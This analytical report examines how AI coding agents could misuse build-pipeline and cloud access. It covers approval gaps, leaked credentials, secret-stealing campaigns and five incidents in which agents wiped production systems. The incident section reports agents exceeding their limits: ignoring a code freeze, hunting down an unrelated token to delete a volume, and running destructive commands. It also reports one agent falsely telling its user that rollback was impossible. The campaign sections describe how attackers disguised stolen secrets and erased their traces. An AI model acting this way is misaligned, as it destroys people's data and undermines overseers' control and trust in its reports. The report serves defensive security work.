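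Another gap arises because, as HashiCorp explains, Terraform never applies the plan attached to a pull request. After the merge, the pipeline makes a new plan from the main branch, which may differ from the one the reviewer saw if other changes have arrived since the review. A second approval, of a saved plan, closes the gap because Terraform then makes exactly the changes in that plan.

An approval may also cover fewer files than the reviewer assumes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies approvals that apply to a single file or command, such as a workflow file that tells Terraform to apply whatever is in a certain folder. If someone edits a file in that folder after the approval, the deployment will do something different, but a check that compares the workflow file with the approved version will still pass.

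Hossen defines a task's authority set as all the files in the repository that the configuration makes the task read, including the approved file. An approval is sound if it covers every file in this set, so approving a single file is sound only if the task reads no other file in the repository.

Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories to measure how often this matters. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All of them were part of ordinary development. Hossen also tried two harmful edits on local copies of public repositories. One gave a deployed role write access to a storage bucket, and the other lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check on the approved file.

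The 54.6% figure is uncertain. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Hossen also searched for repositories whose workflows rely on other files, so the share in repositories generally could be quite different. The problem doesn't affect an ordinary pull request review in the same way, because the reviewer can see every file the pull request changes.

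Some workflows look up a branch by name after a reviewer approves a deployment, then run whatever the branch contains at that point, which may include changes the reviewer never saw. For a single deployment, the remedy is to run the exact commit that the reviewer approved.

Standing approvals are harder to fix. Many Claude Code users have written shell allow-rules that check only the text of a command, not the files it reads. If a rule allows a deployment command, an agent can edit the Terraform files and run the command without a new prompt. Hossen proposes asking for approval again whenever a file in the authority set changes, which would have happened on about one commit in ten in the sample.

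Someone first has to list the files, and agents did not do this reliably. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to record the files behind four tasks, 59 of the 62 records were complete. Two of the other three were for a Terraform deployment and left out all of its Terraform files, and nothing in the records showed that these were missing. Hossen concludes that the system checking the approval should not rely on the agent's list. It could instead use a saved Terraform plan, which contains the configuration behind it, or a list that the team keeps in the repository.

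### Old faults and known remedies

The design is largely not specific to AI. A human developer with write access can use a pipeline's role in the same way, and the remedies have been available for years. Teams can protect branches, require a second person's approval, replace stored keys with short-lived credentials, and narrow both the role and its trust rule.

*Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that in 2023 several groups of researchers found companies whose trust rules didn't test the subject, so any GitHub user could take the role. Security researchers at the dating company Tinder also found that misconfigured rules were common, according to *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*. The trackr.live blog post *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* reports that Datadog Security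 Labs scanned public repositories and found more than 500 roles with a missing or overly broad subject condition, in over 275 accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Cloud providers and code hosts have fixed some of the faults themselves.

AWS now refuses to create or update a role for certain shared identity providers unless the role's trust rule tests specific parts of the signed statement, according to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. In February, AWS (2026) announced that trust rules could be narrower because they could test more of the details that GitHub supplies. Separately, someone who took over an abandoned organisation's name on GitHub could produce the same subject as the previous owner. To prevent this, GitHub (2026) includes permanent ID numbers in the subject by default for repositories created after 15 July 2026.

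These fixes mainly stop outsiders from exploiting a faulty trust rule. An agent working in a repository that the rule is meant to admit already has access, so what matters for that agent is how much the role can do and who must approve its use.

The available data on safeguards come mostly from vendors, whose samples may not represent all organisations. Datadog, a cloud-monitoring company, found in 2024 that 63% of organisations had used a long-lived credential at least once to authenticate a GitHub pipeline. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of DevSecOps study* (McCune, Art and DePinto, 2025) reported that use of long-lived credentials in pipelines was slowly decreasing. The 63% figure may overstate the problem, because an organisation that used such a credential once counts the same as one that uses them everywhere.

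In April 2026, Orca Security, another vendor, found that 26.35% of repositories did not require code review before merging. It also found that 24.82% were created before GitHub's 2023 change to the default permissions of job tokens, and so might still have the earlier settings. Neither figure shows whether these repositories control any infrastructure, and a team may reasonably skip reviews in a repository that holds only notes or experiments.

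Third-party components in the pipeline are another weak point. GitHub workflows often use actions, which are ready-made steps that other people publish. These run inside the job and may be able to use its credentials. A team can pin an action to an exact commit so that new versions don't run automatically. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) reports that only 4% of organisations pinned all the actions they took from GitHub's marketplace, while 71% never pinned any. An agent with permission to release a popular action could therefore send a change into many organisations' pipelines, some of which will have powerful cloud roles.

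Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had a GitHub workflow that was vulnerable to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. An attacker would need an exploit to use either fault, so the figure is weak evidence about granted access, but it suggests that organisations can be slow to adopt known remedies. The work involved may be part of the reason. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* notes that separate trust rules for each job or repository become hard to audit as their number grows.

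None of these figures measures how much a pipeline's cloud role can do, which made the largest difference in the pricing service example. Hossen cites research that found that nearly all GitHub workflows have more privileges than they need, but a workflow's permissions on GitHub are separate from its role in the cloud.

Agents may also make the safeguards harder to maintain. A person might make a few infrastructure changes in a day and wait for a review of each, while an agent can write a change, run a plan, check the result and try again many times in an hour. A team that wants this speed has a reason to drop the review, or to widen the role so that fewer attempts fail. A narrow role makes some attempts fail, but unlike review, it doesn't take more of people's time as the number of changes grows.

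## Measurements of credentials in repositories and build systems

A narrow cloud role limits the rights an operator gives an agent, but not what the agent can do with a working key left in a file it reads. In the PocketOS incident, covered in the next section, an agent used a token it had found this way. How often this could happen depends on how many keys are in the places agents read, how many still work and what they give access to. Security companies have counted the keys and tested some of them, but have published much less about what the keys give access to.

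### Finding a secret and testing it

The most detailed counts come from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning and monitors public commits on GitHub. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added a record 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets (secrets written directly into a file) to public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

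GitGuardian finds candidate secrets with two types of detector. Specific detectors look for the known format of one service's keys, such as a fixed prefix or a built-in checksum, so false matches are rare. These detectors found 55.4% of the secrets in 2025. Generic detectors look for random-looking text in a context that suggests a password or private key. They catch credentials with no standard format, but also many strings that only resemble credentials. GitGuardian removes most of those strings with a machine-learning filter. It reports precision of about 99% for the filter in internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

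A scanner checks whether a key still works by trying it on the service that issued it. Each service needs its own checker, and GitGuardian has seen keys for more than 1,270 providers. It currently can't test 1.3 million secrets, 17,000 of which it rates as critical. A successful test shows only that the service accepts the key. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working keys are low-risk, for example because they open only a test system. The 28.65 million figure is therefore a count of probable secrets and doesn't show how many would let an agent change a live system.

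Many leaked credentials keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The retest covered only credentials that had already passed a validity check, so the report is too broad when it also describes the figure as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022. GitGuardian says many teams don't replace leaked credentials because doing so can break every build system and container that uses them.

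### Commits written with an agent

GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of the public commits in 2025 that name Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits that year. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, roughly level with humans.

The annual and monthly figures are hard to reconcile. The annual average of 3.2% is slightly above the highest monthly rate, even though the rate had fallen by more than half by December, when Claude Code was producing over two million commits a month. GitGuardian does not explain the difference. The December figure is more relevant to current agents, though the models and tools have changed since then.

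The comparison does not show that the agent caused the extra leaks. Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as human ones for much of the year, so each had more text that could contain a secret. People who had only recently started to program may also have relied on it more. GitGuardian stresses that a person decides what to commit. The figures cover agents as a source of leaked keys, which other agents might find, but not whether agents use the keys they find.

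### The places an agent reads

The table shows GitGuardian's results for different places where an agent might come across a credential.

| Place | How common candidate secrets were | Share of those secrets that worked when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub repositories | In 5.6% of repositories | No overall figure |
| Companies' internal repositories | In 32.2% of repositories | No overall figure |
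| Self-hosted GitLab servers left open to the web | In 12% of repositories | 12% |
| Docker images in registries left open to the web | In 18% of images | 15% |
| Agent tool configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 unique secrets | 8.8% |
| Machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware | 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines | At least 11% |

The figure for internal repositories matters most for companies because their agents usually work there. GitGuardian thinks developers are less careful in private repositories because they assume nobody outside will see the code. The sample presumably consists of GitGuardian's customers' repositories. Companies that buy a scanner may have more leaked secrets than average, or may take more care, so it is hard to know which way the sample is biased. A repository counts if it contains even one candidate secret, whether or not that secret works.

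For the GitLab and Docker figures, GitGuardian searched the internet for servers that anyone could read without a login. (GitLab is a code host that companies can run themselves, and a Docker image packages an application with the files it needs to run.) The owners of such servers are probably careless in other ways too, so the rates may be too high for well-run companies, but the difference between GitLab and Docker is still informative. Only 2% of the code-host credentials found in GitLab repositories worked, compared with 40% of those found in Docker images. For cloud credentials, the shares were 47% and 60%. GitGuardian concludes that credentials closer to production are more likely to work. An agent that builds or debugs images may therefore find more usable keys than one that only edits source code.

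The agent configuration files mostly specify how an AI system connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular tools, which show users how to write an API key or a full database password into the file. An agent may have good reason to open these files when a tool stops working. The valid keys included database logins as well as keys for web search and design tools, so some would give an agent access to stored data, while others would let it do little more than run up charges.

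The data closest to what an agent sees in a terminal or a pipeline job come from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, which spread through malicious npm packages that searched each machine for secrets during installation. GitGuardian later scanned what the malware had collected and found that at least 3,760 of the unique secrets still worked, or roughly one for every two machines. GitHub tokens were the most common type among these. About 30% of machines held more than ten secrets of any kind, and 5% held over 100.

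About 59% of the infected machines were pipeline runners, the computers that run build and release jobs. The credentials for a single job on a runner may give access to more systems than those on a developer's laptop. The credential count is probably lower than the number actually on the machines, because the malware did not search agents' memory folders or editor caches, and some owners had presumably revoked their keys by the time of the analysis.

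Secrets also appear outside code. In 28% of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira or Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. An agent connected to chat and ticketing systems can therefore find keys that a scan of the repositories would miss.

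### GhostAction and the effect of an approval hold

These surveys count secrets left in readable places, but not secrets that a pipeline stores properly, which a person or agent with write access can often extract by changing what a job does. Two attack campaigns in autumn 2026, GhostAction and wfx-loot, give a rough idea of how many secrets attackers can get this way. In both, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to try to collect secrets from the repositories those credentials could change, without exploiting a flaw in GitHub.

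The GhostAction attack first appeared in September 2025. The attackers added a workflow that looked like a security check but sent the repository's secrets to their own server. According to GitGuardian's *GhostAction campaign*, they took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, an average of about four per repository.

On 28 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would automatically hold workflow runs it identified as potentially malicious until someone with write access approved them. Approval requires a logged-in web session, so an attacker with only a stolen token could not give it. An agent with only a token could not either, but an agent that could control its user's browser could.

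GhostAction returned in August and September but stole far fewer secrets. *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, a Spanish-language ENTER.CO news report based partly on GitGuardian's research, gives a total of 26 secrets from 13 of the 772 affected repositories. GitHub's approval checks had stopped most of the runs. The comparison is inexact because the two waves differed in other ways, but the attackers had much the same kind of access both times. The drop from about four secrets per repository to 26 across 772 repositories is good evidence that a platform can sharply reduce the number of secrets attackers steal through write access without removing that access.

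A larger wave followed on 8 and 9 October, when about 1,900 stolen accounts planted workflows in more than 30,000 repositories. The attackers sought 3,174 secrets, but GitGuardian does not know how many they obtained. GitHub began blocking the workflow on 9 October, and GitGuardian found that further waves on 10 and 12 October took nothing. The security company Socket found that the workflow had run successfully in some repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026).

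This version also searched each repository's full Git history for cloud and AI keys. Deleting a key from the current files leaves it in the history, where anyone who can read the repository can find and use it until someone revokes it. An agent could find such a key while searching old commits for the cause of a bug.

### Why private repositories may yield more

GitHub's hold covers only public repositories on github.com. This limit matters because the attackers in a third campaign, which Wiz named Gheist, used one tool on both public and private repositories. The tool created a branch with a workflow that re-encoded the repository's secrets, so that GitHub's filter would not recognise them, and printed them into its own log. The tool then downloaded the log and deleted the run.

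Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that every run Wiz examined in a public repository stayed on hold. The workflows did run in private repositories. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) adds that the victims' own workflows also started on the attackers' branches and assumed roles in Amazon's cloud. In those organisations, anyone with write access to a repository could start a job with cloud rights without approval.

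GhostAction's low yield in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could get from a company's private repositories. It may also be a poor guide for public ones, because GitHub holds runs that look malicious, and a workflow edit that an agent makes as part of its normal work may not look malicious. A misaligned agent could also deliberately make its edit look ordinary.

### wfx-loot and the 3% figure

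The second campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November. The attackers first opened a harmless pull request in each repository to test whether the stolen token could write there. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 probed repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. About a sixth of the pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account did not own but could access as a collaborator or organisation member.

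TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the malicious script ran in at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those probed. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives later counts of about 66,500 probes and 1,970 confirmed thefts, almost the same ratio.

The 3% is closer to the share of writable repositories where the attackers both saw an opportunity and left visible evidence of using it than to the attacks' success rate. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, an analysis by a pipeline security company, points out that a probe is not an attempt to steal anything. The attackers pushed the script only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup would let it run. StepSecurity puts the number of these repositories in the thousands. A repository with no active pipeline, for example, has no job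 for the script to run in.

The true number is probably higher. The attackers usually reverted their change and deleted the run and its logs within a minute, sometimes leaving only a gap in the numbering of the repository's runs. Aikido could count only publicly visible cases, and the script had settings for private repositories. But a run in a repository with no stored secrets might yield only a job token that soon expires, so the number of runs doesn't show how many valuable credentials the attackers obtained.

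The 3% is also a poor estimate of what a typical agent could reach. Stolen tokens give access to whatever projects their owners have accumulated, including abandoned ones. Some of the repositories in GhostAction's October wave had been inactive for a decade. Teams tend to use agents on active projects with working pipelines, where secrets are much more likely to be available. But the attackers could try tens of thousands of repositories and exploit the few where the attack worked, while an agent usually has access to only a handful.

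The script's later actions are more relevant to the question of chokepoints. It used stolen credentials to enter cloud accounts and create long-lived keys in them. In Amazon's cloud, it changed a role's trust rule to accept any account, and it added a similar way back into Microsoft's cloud, so replacing the stolen credentials would not shut the attackers out. It also got past branch protection by forging passing test results.

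Some projects publish a new version automatically when their code changes, so the script also went out in one PHP package and two versions of a Go module. The copies in the Go module were harmless to users because Go never runs the file that contained them. Aikido believes the attackers wanted pipeline secrets and were not trying to spread through packages, although at least 50 of the compromised users appeared to publish packages. These releases show that write access to a repository can be enough to release a new version when the pipeline publishes without human approval.

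StepSecurity found copies of the script in ordinary shell files that existing jobs already ran, such as `update.sh`, so the attackers did not always need to edit a workflow file. Protecting only the workflow files leaves the same gap that Hossen found in approvals of a single file.

### Fewer and shorter-lived keys

The most direct remedy is to leave fewer keys for an agent to find. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub says that removing long-lived credentials from pipelines is the most effective step a team can take against such attacks. One way to do this is trusted publishing, in which a package registry verifies the pipeline job's identity, so the job doesn't need a stored token. Keys that expire within an hour also reduce the risk, because an agent that finds one in a file a month later can't use it.

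Short-lived credentials still need narrow roles. The wfx-loot script used temporary access to create permanent keys, which it could do only where the cloud role allowed it.

GitHub also now offers staged publishing for npm, which teams have to turn on themselves. A pipeline can upload a new version with its own credentials, but the version isn't published until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication step. An agent that controlled the pipeline could therefore prepare a release but not complete it.

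Another new control, which GitHub (2026) introduced as a public preview in June, lets administrators list the accounts and events that may start a pipeline workflow. This could keep an agent with its own account from starting any job, but if the agent works under a developer's account, the rule treats them the same.

### Scanning and revoking

Secret scanning can stop a key from entering a repository. GitHub's Push Protection does this for common types of credential, and GitGuardian thinks it helps explain why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable. Scanning is weaker for new services, because their key formats must first be added to the scanner. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025.

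Scanning helps much less with keys that have already leaked, because someone still has to revoke them. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million email alerts in 2025. In a separate campaign, it told 600 organisations about exposed private keys and received replies to fewer than 10% of its messages. GhostAction's victims were also slow to respond, and had cleaned up only 124 of the 772 affected repositories by 5 October. The attackers had revived 92 old workflows that nobody had deleted. In November, the people behind wfx-loot, probably a different group, inserted their script into more than 100 of GhostAction's workflow files.

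GitHub has tried to shorten this delay by letting anyone who finds a leaked GitHub token submit it for revocation. GitHub can revoke these tokens because it issued them. If an internal repository contains a database password, only the team that runs the database can replace it.

### Brokers that keep the key from the agent

Scanning and revoking help with keys that nobody meant the agent to have. But an agent needs some credentials for its work, such as a login for the code host, and a broker can use these on the agent's behalf without showing them to it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes Terok, an open-source system that does this. Terok runs each agent in a container and keeps the real keys outside the container. As in Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy adds the keys to outgoing requests. The proxy also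 hides the key that the agent's software needs to reach its language model.

A broker stops the agent from copying a key, sending it to someone else or keeping it for later, but does not by itself stop the agent from misusing it. If the broker adds an administrator's key to every request for the cloud account, the agent can delete a database without seeing the key. To prevent this, the operator still has to give the broker a credential with narrow permissions or make the broker check each request.

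In Terok, the agent pushes its code to a private copy of the repository, and a person decides what to forward to the real one, so no pipeline job starts on an unreviewed change. Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that this review is difficult, particularly if the agent is trying to hide something. A firewall also blocks connections to any host the user has not approved.

Terok's protection holds whatever the agent intends, but it depends on the container and the host computer being secure. The paper describes the design but doesn't test it against attacks. The vault protects only the keys that someone has put in it. The agent works on a copy of the original repository, which could include a password from an old commit. The firewall would limit where the agent could use that password, but a team would still need a scanner to find it and someone to revoke it.

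## Cases in which agents damaged production systems without an attacker

Between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents destroyed live data or services in at least five cases later described in detail. No outsider steered the agent in any of them, unlike in the Amazon Q case in the next section. In four cases the agent used access its operator had given it, and in the fifth, at PocketOS, it used a token it had found.

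| Case | Right used | Granted or found | Instruction given | Missing check | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Direct access to the app's only database | Granted by the platform's default setup | Change nothing during a code freeze | Separate development database; a freeze enforced by software | 1,206 executive records and over 1,190 company profiles deleted | Rollback worked |
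| Kiro and AWS, December 2025 | A role with production access | Granted through a misconfigured role | Fix a minor bug, by one account | Mandatory peer review | One service down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Service restored |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The developer's cloud rights, used through Terraform | Granted | Delete only the duplicates and leave production alone | Review of the plan; deletion protection | Production infrastructure and 2.5 years of course data deleted | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
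| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token for the hosting service | Found | Routine work in a test environment | Narrower token; delay on deletions | Production database deleted | Old backup at first, then full recovery within days |
| Supabase, July 2026 | Write access to the live database | Granted | Rework some pages and fix database problems | Separate test database; approval of destructive commands | All 22 tables reset | Most content recovered or rebuilt |

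### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build and run applications by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, began using it in July 2025. According to his account on SaaStr, the development and live versions of his app shared a database, which he had not expected. The agent could therefore change live records whenever it worked on the app.

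Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran destructive commands that deleted the records, apparently after some database queries came back empty. SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) gives the same number just after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear whether all eleven warnings were about the freeze.

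The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that users had no way to enforce a freeze on such services. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A confident wrong guess would explain the false claim equally well. Lemkin could have checked the claim in Replit's quick-start guide, which, The Stack points out, said that a rollback covers database changes. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

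Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began giving each app separate development and production databases, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr doubts that this mode would enforce a real freeze. The separate databases are the stronger fix because they keep the agent away from live data even if it ignores an instruction.

The Stack is sceptical about parts of the story. Lemkin did not publish his full prompts, so outsiders can't check exactly what he told the agent. The Stack also thinks "production" overstates the status of a project he had built within days to test the service.

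### Kiro and the AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in a region in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary, the Financial Times linked the failure to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

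@IT, a Japanese technology site, adds that Kiro's task was to fix a minor bug and that it had the same permissions as an operator. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon's account, says Kiro tore down and replaced the system through CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It stresses that the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon does not say in the rebuttal how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro did.

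Amazon's account and the newspaper's conflict less than their dispute suggests. The newspaper's sources describe the action the agent chose, while Amazon explains why that action was possible. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the engineer, or an agent using the engineer's role, could previously change the live service without a second person's review.

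The Financial Times also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon denied that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

A further dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the case provides little evidence about agents' access, because a person made the change.

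### A deleted course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure behind its course platform. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he was not a beginner who had misunderstood the tool. He describes what happened in Grigorev (2026), *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and added some details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

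The deletion depended on which state file Terraform was using:

1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website on the course platform's existing setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he declined.
2. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and planned to create them all again. Claude Code was running without permission checks and began to apply the plan while he was still taking it in.
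3. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across in an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which it described as cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it proceed. The state file now listed the production systems, so Terraform deleted those.

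The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The deletion also removed its automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill to get faster help.

An ordinary permission prompt might not have helped, because Grigorev saw the command and accepted it. He misunderstood its effect because a file the command read had changed, which is the gap Hossen found in approvals. A plan of the deletions would have listed the production database and given him a chance to notice it.

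After the incident, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He also turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. He told Rootly that he had moved the new website to a separate Terraform project but kept both projects in one AWS account, because running two accounts would be too much work for one person.

### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's production database, which was hosted by Railway. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, published his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

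Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to control the service, the agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds. The API did not require confirmation.

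Crane describes the credential as a token he had created to add and remove custom domains, and says he did not know it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a token with access to the whole account, stored on the user's machine. Both descriptions appear to refer to the same token.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane had a safer option. Crane says every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one that covers a single project and can be limited to one environment, but admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because apart from a login system for third-party apps, nothing on Railway's list limits a token to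 one kind of operation, such as managing domains. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, criticises both the token's powers and PocketOS's decision to store it where it did.

By either account, the agent found the credential and used it without exploiting a flaw. Railway's API treated the request like a valid one from a pipeline. Railway's dashboard, which people normally used, already delayed this kind of deletion by 48 hours so that users could undo it, but the API carried it out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to its API.

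Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, so on Saturday morning drivers arrived at PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, which had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. He believed that the newer backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, so Crane's description of the loss is out of date.

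### Supabase and the shadow database

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, wiped a personal website's database, hosted on Supabase, within about ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair problems on its own, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) also records that the developer had granted production access.

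The agent was using Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through a series of files called migrations. Prisma works out what structure the files should produce by emptying a disposable "shadow database" and replaying them there. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of the structure, but gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

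The reset removed users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two of the 22 tables disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, so in this case its report was accurate. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

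People can make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's support forum, azarapersi describes running the same command with a production address and losing every table. azarapersi writes "I ran" the command and mentions no agent.

Prisma itself partly blames the design of such tools for these losses, which Madden (2026) calls "tool failures" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Prisma emptied the shadow database without asking for confirmation, and its documentation could only warn users not to enter the wrong address. Madden is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, but the post is also an admission that the company's earlier design was dangerous.

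Madden mentions another case, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a similar loss, in which the agent automatically picked up the production address from a settings file in its working folder. An operator can therefore give an agent production access without deciding to.

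### Agent error or access error

People involved in these cases disagree about the cause. Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders". Crane blames Cursor's safeguards as well as Railway's design. Amazon, which sells Kiro, told the Financial Times that the December outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to Gizmodo. Operators and vendors do not always blame each other, however. Grigorev calls the deletion his own fault, and Replit's chief executive accepted that his company's product should never have allowed what happened in Lemkin's case.

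If access settings were the whole cause, people with the same rights would do similar damage about as often as agents, and changing the model would make little difference. If the agent's judgement were the main cause, those people would do such damage less often, and the agents' rate would vary by model. Testing these predictions would require counts of destructive actions by people and agents doing similar work with similar rights, which none of these accounts provides.

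The cases give some support to both explanations. The forum post shows that a person can wipe a database the same way the Supabase agent did, and most of the fixes narrowed access, added a reviewer or made deletions easier to undo. But Grigorev says that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state file and then run the destroy command. At PocketOS, the agent chose to delete a volume without being asked, then searched for a credential that would let it. A narrower token would have stopped the deletion, but the token's broad access doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the volume.

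Amazon is right that a person using the misconfigured role could have caused the same outage, but a person fixing a minor bug wouldn't necessarily have been as likely to delete the environment. The expected harm depends on both how much damage the agent's access allows and how often the agent takes damaging actions. An operator can check the role's permissions before starting the agent, but can't check the agent's future decisions in the same way.

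Using a stronger model did not prevent the two most recent losses. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model and had written safety rules for the project. The Supabase developer complained that weaker models had worked on the same website without wiping it. One developer's experience cannot show that stronger models are more dangerous, especially since the amount of access may also have changed, but it gives operators little reason to rely on a better model instead of limiting access.

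Written instructions also failed in several cases, though not always as clearly as the operators suggest. Lemkin's freeze was a direct order. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user had asked for them. Its wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, though a careful person would have understood its purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model built for long tasks had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Posting publicly is different from deleting a database, but a model that can post to GitHub against its instructions may also be able to publish code if its credentials allow it.

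Who was responsible is a separate question from what caused the damage. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, accuses Crane of blaming "high-tech code-autocomplete" for his company's decisions. Crane could be responsible for where he stored the token even if the agent's behaviour made the loss much more likely.

### Self-selected reports and confessions

These reports are good evidence that an agent can destroy a live system with ordinary access. Each plausibly explains how the agent caused the damage without an exploit, and in the PocketOS case, the customer and the hosting company independently describe the same request. The cases are weaker evidence about supply-chain chokepoints, because no agent released software that others then installed. The damage at PocketOS spread to the firms that relied on its service, and Amazon's outage affected one tool in one region.

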